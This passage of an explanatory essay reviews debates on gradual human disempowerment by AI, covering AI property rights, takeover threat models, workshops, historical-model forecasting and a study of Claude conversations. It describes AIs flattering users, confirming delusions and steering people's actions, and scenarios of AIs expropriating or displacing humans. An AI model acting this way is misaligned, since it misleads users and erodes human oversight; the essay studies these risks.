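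| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 163 | 383 | 30% | 33% |
| 50 | 395 | 91,004 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

After 20 years, people have about 80% more income, but it buys only a third as much land because total income has grown to about five and a half times its original level. After 50 years, they have more than four times their original income but can afford almost no land.

This result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If human income also grew 20% a year, people would keep their 90% indefinitely. The gap can arise even if machines invest no better than people do. If all capital earns 20% a year, people spend 85% of their income, and machines reinvest everything, human income grows at 3%. People who spent very little could keep up, as Davidson pointed out, so the likely result is a small number of lasting fortunes.

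The illustration requires machines, or companies that no human really controls, to keep what they earn. Davidson saw no competitive reason for that, since a person can compete perfectly well by having an AI make money for them. Duvenaud doubted that the most productive and charismatic beings in a society would go without legal rights forever. He also objected that Davidson's argument about subsistence wages would imply that no company could ever grow, since competition pushes revenue down towards costs. In his view, some AIs would earn a little extra, reinvest it and gain lasting advantages from size. Davidson agreed that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence level, but thought they might come close.

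Others want AIs to own property because they think it would protect people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib model humans and AIs under present law as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other, no matter what the other does. They would let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides gain more from trade than from conflict. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether capable AIs would then soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing something.

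Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have reason not to rob people, even people who did nothing but collect rent, because an AI that helped to do so would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. He compares this to Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion and which the other 49 states could take by amending the constitution. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would then trust property rights anywhere, and the economy would collapse, as Russia's did when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation from 1918.

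Assadi says his argument fails if one AI gets far ahead of everyone else or if AIs can act together perfectly. He also accepts that total expropriation may have benefited the British settlers in Tasmania, who met a much weaker people with whom they shared no legal system. So he wants AIs to enter human institutions gradually.

His case against outright seizure is good, but partial expropriation, which he also discussed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), is harder to rule out. Duvenaud's example is the property tax, which people already defend because it moves the elderly out of houses they no longer need. Such a tax could force people off their land without making any AI fear for its own property. Letting AIs save and invest could protect what people own, but it would also create the fast-growing income in the table and so could shrink people's share.

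Wiblin doubted that anyone would bother to take people's land, because the Earth has only a tiny part of the solar system's resources and AIs would lose almost nothing by leaving it to humans. Duvenaud asked who would promise to leave it. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives next to it gains by taking a little more.

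Duvenaud's reply succeeds for most people, since they own little and would have no wages to fall back on, but it is much weaker for the rich. He suggested that an oligarch or a government would eventually prefer some successor to ordinary humans, such as a simulation of humanity's greatest moments. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be extremely cheap, even if each person could have up to eight children. Duvenaud admits he has no decisive argument that people couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

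### Advice from aligned AI

If people could see disempowerment coming, they might stop it. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when each could have a truthful, superintelligent adviser. Cooperation is easier to sustain in a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could also help them write and enforce agreements. He adds that a slow problem is easier to understand once it has begun, so it may make sense to leave most of the work on it until then.

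Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good advice is the biggest reason for hope. His first doubt is that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. His example of the First World War is a poor one, because many leaders in 1914 expected a short war and better advice might have changed their minds. His other example, companies becoming more bureaucratic, fits better because everyone recognises the process and it happens anyway, though the stakes are far lower.

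On LessWrong, Duvenaud said he thinks the matter would be settled by knowing whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with its own AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make binding threats before the other side could, while the states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of a trap. He said he wasn't certain which would happen.

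Another of the paper's authors added that cooperation creates a bargaining problem, since there is often no obviously correct way to divide the gains. A leader might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards. Davidson thought this scenario still involved misalignment, because the leader could instead hand power to an AI that represented the leader's interests.

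Duvenaud's second doubt is whether ordinary people would get the good advice. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs. But a government might also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest, and few governments would tolerate an AI that could organise their removal. He expects officials to have systems that do whatever they're told, and everyone else to have "hobbled civilian versions".

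This is the stronger of the two doubts, since it doesn't depend on anyone failing to see the danger. But it explains how citizens could lose power to their rulers, while Davidson had asked how the rulers could lose it too. Kulveit argued that a government's AIs would serve the government as an institution. If they served the president personally, the country would already have become a dictatorship. The government's nominal head would approve the AIs' decisions without really making them. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice this and change the AIs' goals.

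Davidson then tried to build a better case for the paper. In his scenario, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, and companies stop selling truthful ones because the truth makes the companies look bad. Rival states can't verify each other's AIs because neither will share its training data. Duvenaud supported this case by pointing out that leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected. He still thought it unlikely, because AIs have to be accurate wherever people can check their answers, and that accuracy may carry over to other subjects.

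Duvenaud's best argument against waiting is that people could get the tools for a worldwide agreement after they have lost the power to shape it. He expects human influence, which is high now, to fall while the ability to coordinate, which is low now, improves. Davidson's plan depends on the warnings coming while people can still act on them, and nobody knows whether they will.

### Whether replacement would be bad

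Some people expect AIs to replace humans and don't mind. Davidson thinks refusing to give aligned AIs control could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Wiblin gave Duvenaud a harder case, in which future AIs have preferences and wellbeing but most humans don't care. Permanent human control could then mean permanent mistreatment of AIs, and anyone who values wellbeing might prefer the AIs to take over.

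Duvenaud agrees that the danger is real, because people have strong incentives not to ask whether a machine is suffering as long as it does useful work. But he argues that human civilisation produced slavery without anyone directing it towards that, and that an AI civilisation could likewise enslave its weaker AIs. He thinks it would be a happy coincidence if giving up human control were the best way to prevent this.

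That is a reply to people who would simply let competition run, but not to those who would deliberately hand control to AIs that care about wellbeing. Duvenaud disagrees less with the second group. He told 80,000 Hours that a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AIs. His condition is that people would approve of how the AIs had been running things if the AIs ever asked them.

This reflects Duvenaud's moral anti-realism. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, much as the Earth went round the Sun before anybody knew it. Duvenaud says he takes morality very seriously, but he thinks the facts about what is good depend on what is in people's heads.

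This affects how he answers a common argument against value lock-in, which means fixing a set of values permanently. If people a thousand years ago had locked in their values, the argument goes, they would have prevented all the moral progress since. People today should therefore expect their descendants to find today's values just as mistaken, and shouldn't impose them on the future.

Duvenaud calls this "a moral optical illusion". Judged by present standards, the past looks worse the further back one goes, because its standards were increasingly different from today's. Future standards will differ from today's too, so by present standards the future should look worse than today, even though extending the past trend would suggest further improvement. Future people will be pleased with their own values whatever those are.

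Duvenaud concludes that people should want to lock in their values, almost by definition, because it isn't clear how something can be your value if you are content to see it change. He wouldn't lock in the details. If somebody wants moral views to keep developing, he says, that development is the value to protect. This qualification makes his position more reasonable but much less distinctive, since it allows any change that people would endorse and excludes only change that competition forces on them.

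Wiblin gave the realist's answer that if people had locked in their science in the year 1000, they would have stayed wrong, and the same could be true of ethics. Duvenaud's argument shows that apparent progress isn't proof of real progress, but it doesn't show that there was none. Some people gave up defending slavery because others persuaded them that it contradicted principles they already held. They improved by their own earlier standards, which the optical illusion can't explain.

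Duvenaud replied that moral realism makes no practical difference. Evolution doesn't select for morality, and he expects AI successors that come out of competition to care about growth. If people today happen to value what is truly good, they have to preserve it. This is a good reply unless intelligent beings tend to discover moral truth. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, has moved towards hoping for something like this. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes him as a moral realist who now puts the probability of doom at 5%. He expects the good AIs to be similar enough to form a defensive coalition against the rogue ones. Duvenaud finds it odd to suppose that AIs would recognise an important moral truth that people had missed.

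Duvenaud also thinks most people care about the distant future more than they realise. At first he wasn't bothered by the thought of another race running the Earth in a thousand years. Then he thought about his children having children, and asked on which day somebody would kill, starve or replace them.

Duvenaud expects support for aligning AI to humanity to become unfashionable. He thinks people will see AIs making the best culture and want to be on the winning side, while defenders of human values will look reactionary. The Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025) also discusses this possibility.

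### A fast takeover first

Misaligned AIs or a small group of people could prevent gradual disempowerment by seizing power first, and Davidson thinks both dangers deserve more attention. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the problem of keeping control alongside much more capable AIs "Phase 2", which people will face only if they survive the earlier dangers.

Assadi thinks a sudden leap is unlikely. He uses a model by Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AIs that improve their own software set off an explosion, and if it is below 1, the improvement gradually slows. Assadi gave about even odds that r had been above 1 in recent history. But he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed during one and AIs would have to generate their own data. He made that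 estimate around the start of 2026, and AI systems have taken on much more of the research since then.

Duvenaud mostly accepts the objection, because he expects a coup, an alignment failure or some other fast takeover to cut the gradual process short. He says research on sudden loss of control is still massively underfunded. He thinks work on keeping institutions aligned with people is even more neglected relative to its importance, but also much harder to make progress on.

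If Duvenaud is right that gradual losses of human control come first and make a sudden takeover easier, they are worth preventing even if a coup is what finally ends human control. His theory explains little about a takeover that happens while people still run the economy and the army.

Duvenaud told Wiblin he put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80%. He used "doom" to mean a world in which almost everything he values is gone, which could include one where people survive only as poor computer copies that nobody ever runs. He reasoned that every species so far has either evolved into something unrecognisable or died out, and that humans face the same outcomes by default.

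The figure depends heavily on his values. If he counted a flourishing competitive future without people as good, he would put the probability of doom at only 5 to 10%. The remaining danger would be a permanent world power that locked in the wrong values. So 60 to 75 percentage points of his estimate come from futures that someone with different values might welcome. Comparing his estimate with Dalrymple's 5% is therefore not very informative unless both men mean the same thing by doom.

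Duvenaud also assumes in his forecast that competition will probably defeat any attempt at lasting global control, as it has defeated every empire so far. Wiblin had the opposite intuition, because the number of independent states has fallen as travel and communication have become faster. Duvenaud said nobody should take his answer on that question very seriously. Wiblin had asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave only the total.

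## Workshops, forecasting and other responses, 2025 to 2026

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in their original paper that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They sorted possible remedies into four groups: measuring the loss of human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and "system-wide alignment", or keeping a whole society of people and machines in line with human interests.

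The limits they suggest include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AIs may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be stopgaps. Each rule reduces the value AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the more a company gains by evading the rule. A country that adopts the rules on its own may also fall behind others.

To strengthen people's influence, Duvenaud and his co-authors suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. They don't assume more democracy is always safer. A direct democracy, for example, would leave the state more exposed to a culture that had already turned against people's interests. System-wide alignment is still a research programme, and they admit they have no compelling picture of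 what it should achieve. Duvenaud's projects since then have mostly focused on finding such a picture and on forecasting and measurement.

### Three workshops

The first workshop took place in Vancouver on July 14, 2025, alongside the machine learning conference ICML. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit called it "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are There Any Good Ones?" A post-AGI equilibrium is a social arrangement that lasts after AGI despite competition.

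Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a keynote called "Can Goodness Compete?" He asked whether anyone could hold out against "locusts", his name for beings that use every resource to multiply as fast as possible. Duvenaud used space settlement to explain the problem to 80,000 Hours. Using resources slowly yields more computation in the end, so racing to the edge of the reachable universe wastes much of what the settlers gain. But settlers who don't race will arrive after those who do. Over 1,000 light years, a fleet at 99% of the speed of light arrives about ten years before one at 98%, which may be long enough to claim everything there.

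Carlsmith considered a hopeful reply called the strategy-stealing assumption. If good agents can copy whatever bad agents do, they can grow just as fast and use what they gain for better ends later. According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith saw many reasons this might fail. Making AI safe can slow its development and make it more expensive to use. Moral rules are also a disadvantage, since somebody who won't break a promise has fewer options. And people have to spend money on food in the meantime, which is what shrank their share of income in the earlier illustration. The usual answers are to agree not to race or to restrict the forms competition can take.

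Richard Ngo observed that most moral norms developed among rough equals. He expects future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, so he proposed aiming for "healthy asymmetric" relationships, like those between parents and children. An audience member asked how to get the love and care started, and Schaeffer recorded Ngo's answer that there was a lot of work to do. The analogy is weak on this point, because evolution made parents care about children by leaving neglectful parents with fewer descendants, and nothing comparable would make AIs care about people unless somebody arranged it.

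Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made the most concrete proposal, which was to fill the internet with high-quality examples of AIs doing valuable work while acting on good values. Anyone who later trained a model on web text would include these examples, so the model would lean towards good behaviour by default, and a harmful one would be more expensive to make. Duvenaud compared the examples to moral fables. He didn't think they would fully solve any problem, but he was pleased to have an actual idea to discuss.

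Anthropic published some support for this idea in May 2026. In "Teaching Claude Why", Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour, and that some alignment training carried over to very different situations. But Anthropic deliberately trained on stories it had chosen, whereas Steinhardt's examples would have to work when mixed into the rest of the web, in models whose developers had not asked for them. They would also not answer the main argument of "Gradual Disempowerment", which assumes that AI systems already behave as their operators want.

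The first workshop also included the exchange over whether competition forces states to neglect their citizens. Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post AGI outcomes* that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests survive, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones, and worried that the event would make it look as if experts were calmly handling the situation.

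The second workshop, on December 3, 2025, overlapped with NeurIPS in San Diego. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, stated the assumptions that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which plans for the economic effects of AI, spoke on what a universal basic income would involve and stressed how expensive a worldwide one would be. Paying eight billion people $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of the world's current output. Rapid growth could make that affordable, but people would need to start receiving the money before they lost the power to demand it.

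Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, asked when competition leads to recognisable values, and argued that many human values are shared by other animals and may therefore not be so fragile. Duvenaud had told 80,000 Hours that sight, memory and communication need no protection, because any successful being will have them, while children's laughter, family farms and particular languages will disappear unless somebody preserves them. If Millidge is right, fewer things will need preserving than Duvenaud fears. But a value can survive without the people who now hold it, so even a future in which machines love their offspring would be little comfort to someone worried about their own grandchildren.

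The organisers announced a third workshop for May 23 and 24, 2026, at Lighthaven in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists Paul Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", Dalrymple on "The Flourishing Coalition" and Krueger on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". It also gives more attention to AIs, including how they will think about themselves and what will shape their dispositions. Duvenaud's recent LessWrong posts show the same interest, with titles such as "The Artificial Self" and "Models differ in identity propensities".

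### What a good future would need

Duvenaud thinks that people, like any ambitious beings, will always optimise for something, and that it will be growth if competition decides. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good outcome people choose their own "fitness function", meaning the traits and behaviour that society rewards with resources and so makes more common.

This is harder than it sounds, because even a generous policy creates selection pressure. Suppose a state divides a fixed sum equally among its citizens. One per cent belong to a group whose couples have four children each, all of whom stay in the group, while all other couples have two. The group doubles every generation. After seven generations it makes up 56% of the population, and everybody's payment has fallen by more than half. The sum could grow, but the recipients would do nothing to make it grow, so a larger share for one person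 would still leave less for others.

A state could limit family size or decide who qualifies, but people would then fight over the limits and definitions. AIs or human-machine hybrids might claim to be human, and they could copy themselves much faster than families grow. Duvenaud also fears for liberalism, which he calls precious and fragile. People who create their own wealth can leave their neighbours to live as they like, but when everyone depends on the same payment, each group has a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less. He was anxious not to encourage that attitude prematurely and said it would be a tragedy if the interview did.

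Rules about who gets resources would also have to apply everywhere, or the fastest-growing group would grow somewhere else. So Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination. He finds that prospect very frightening, because a world authority that got its values wrong could make the mistake permanent. He recommends acting before human influence fades, but acting early makes such a mistake more likely, because people would have worse tools and less idea what they were doing.

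One proposed coordination tool is an AI that rival countries could all inspect and then trust to enforce a treaty. Duvenaud favours developing such tools, but points out that AIs may find them easier to use than people do. He expects that every month somebody will try to start a self-sustaining AI society, for instance by giving an AI a bitcoin wallet and telling it to make money. The same tools could help those AIs work together.

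Another option is to delay AGI. Krueger wears T-shirts to NeurIPS that say "Just don't build AGI", and Duvenaud says he and his co-authors have agreed to make a habit of saying that a coordinated delay would be good. He doesn't expect one, because it would require the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate, and he thinks the three companies are separate because those leaders couldn't agree on exactly this subject. He thinks a realistic delay would end with governments absorbing the private projects. That scares him, but he still considers it slightly better than carrying on.

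### Forecasting with models of the past

People might act sooner, and accept higher costs, if they had forecasts that all sides trusted. Duvenaud's main technical project of this period tries to provide them with historical language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date. (Carl Shulman had suggested the idea on the same podcast earlier.) The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on text up to, say, the end of 1930.
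2. Show it real headlines from 1940 and record how probable it finds each one.
3. Adjust the prompts and extra training around the model until it gives later headlines higher probabilities.
4. Apply the same adjustments to a model trained on text up to 2025, and ask it about 2035.

Researchers usually express the probability as surprise per byte, −log₂(p)/n, where p is the probability of the text and n is its length in bytes. For a 60-byte headline, a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 bits per byte means the model assigns it a probability about a billion times lower.

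Scoring whole headlines avoids a problem with ordinary forecasting questions. People tend to ask about events that happened, so the question itself is a clue. Duvenaud's example is a visitor from the future who asks whether he is worried about Lithuania invading Canada. He wasn't worried before, but the question made him worry. A model that writes headlines freely gets no such clue, because it has to spread its probability over every possible headline. But the score also depends on wording. If the newspapers of 1940 use a new nickname for the president, a model that predicted the event can still score badly because it didn't predict the nickname.

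Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, a first large model of this kind, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Alec Radford was one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The three believed it was the largest model of its type.

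They tested it on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its surprise score rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. One would expect this if the world gradually became less like the one in the training text, but it isn't yet evidence of foresight. Later descriptions also contain newer words, which would raise the score even if the events were predictable.

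Talkie's free-form predictions are less impressive. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely. Its predictions for 2026 included a Europe of a billion people and steamships that take ten days from London to New York, though the fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Talkie was trained on text from all periods before 1931, so its predictions may start from conditions decades older than its cut-off date.

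The more serious problem is that later knowledge got into the training data, for example through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The team built a filter to remove such text, but it missed some. An earlier version with seven billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The full model also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This undermines the second step of the method, because a model trained on text about an event can seem to have predicted it.

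Errors in transcribing old print also hurt training. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. Partly for these reasons, talkie did worse on average than a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of training computation. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

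The team also gave the model a few Python programs as examples and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The edit is tiny, but it suggests that a model whose training text predates digital computers has some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

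Anyone can download talkie under an open licence. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) points out that the chat version isn't purely historical, because the team used modern Claude models to rate its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. The base version avoids this problem, so it is better for forecasting research.

Talkie is only a start on the first two steps. The later steps are harder to trust, because adjustments that work for the 1940s may not work for the 2030s. Duvenaud accepts that history is speeding up, but hopes tests on the past will at least show which kinds of prediction deserve confidence. Most of all, he wants forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted a particular policy, and he thinks markets will undersupply such forecasts. He also admits that his greatest fear is spending his time on enjoyable technical problems instead of important ones.

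### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. Turan, Kulveit and others have since worked on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of precise questions that experts and forecasters could bet on. Duvenaud says he does little of the work himself.

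Most indicators are ambiguous. Duvenaud suggested the rate of sexually transmitted disease as one, but a sharp fall might mean either that people had become isolated and spent their lives in virtual reality or that doctors had found better treatments. The share of GDP going to humans seems more direct, but it would stop being reliable if machines won the legal right to count as human. Good results can also mislead. Duvenaud compared people to a turkey that takes each daily meal as evidence that the farmer is on its side, when he is fattening it for slaughter.

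In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, who worked at Anthropic, wrote the paper with Douglas and Duvenaud, the last author. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support clearing a forest. An AI might wrongly persuade them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

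Researchers can rarely tell a person's real values from a transcript, so the study mainly counts conversations that could involve such distortion. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, though that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases Claude might confirm a user's belief in a plot against them, or agree that they were a prophet. Severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Sharma and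 colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it because "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The cause might be new models, greater trust in AI or a change in who gave feedback. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This last finding matters most for Duvenaud's argument, because a company that trains its models to win approval could make distortion more common without anyone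 wanting it, much as competition for views produces clickbait.

However, the study does not measure the main process described in "Gradual Disempowerment". For example, an accountant who loses her job to AI, understands why and votes according to her values is not situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AIs could connect the two kinds of disempowerment. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and their work reflects human values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture will drift away from those values before AIs completely replace anyone.

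### Who controls the AI

Duvenaud thinks people underestimate the importance of AI constitutions, the written principles that companies train their models to follow. Whoever writes these principles, or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), can influence what millions of people hear about a disputed subject. He expects politicians to notice this. Instead of promising a group a subsidy, they could promise a line telling the AI to put that group first, which would produce "horrible kludge system prompts". He wants people to deliberate over AI constitutions as seriously as they do over national ones.

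He thinks requiring AI simply to obey the law wouldn't settle the matter, because people would then fight over what the law should be. A government could forbid people to organise against a particular group, and every law-abiding AI would then refuse to help them organise.

Events in 2026 partly tested his forecast that a government would demand an AI that never refuses. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026) that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026), the majority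 accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Duvenaud was largely right about what the government would want, although the dispute was over permitted uses and not directly over how often Claude refuses. He had also expected companies to give in one way or another, but Anthropic fought the designation in court. The appeals court's reasoning is closer to what he feared, since a government that distrusts a company's influence over a model has a reason to want that influence for itself.

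The dispute makes open models, which people can download and run themselves, more attractive. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that these may be the only AIs that truly serve their users. He imagines a future Ireland attracting business by letting people write their own system prompts, much as Ireland now does with low corporate taxes, though even that country would probably add a line against conspiring to harm Ireland. He is also very worried that open models could help someone make a biological weapon, and he expects governments to use that danger to justify more control than it requires. A technical way to block such uses without otherwise restricting the models would substantially lower his probability of doom.

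He also advises Workshop Labs, a company that grew out of "The Intelligence Curse", an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on similar themes. The company would train a personal assistant, something like a digital copy of the customer, on data the customer uploads to a secure store. The customer would pay for hosting and keep whatever the copy earned. The company presents this as an alternative to Mechanize, a firm that wants to automate all work centrally, which would leave more of the profits with investors.

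Wiblin asked how a copy of him could compete with the smartest general AI. Duvenaud conceded that in the long run it couldn't, and that the value of personal data would fall towards zero. Until then, people could earn something from what they know about their businesses and relationships. But he told Drago and Laine that their company might be bad in the way he thinks Anthropic is, because it does almost the same thing as the rivals it criticises. If everyone hurries to make a digital copy of themselves, people could become unnecessary sooner. The founders are looking for a way to bind the company to the beneficial version of its plan, but Duvenaud doesn't know what that would be.
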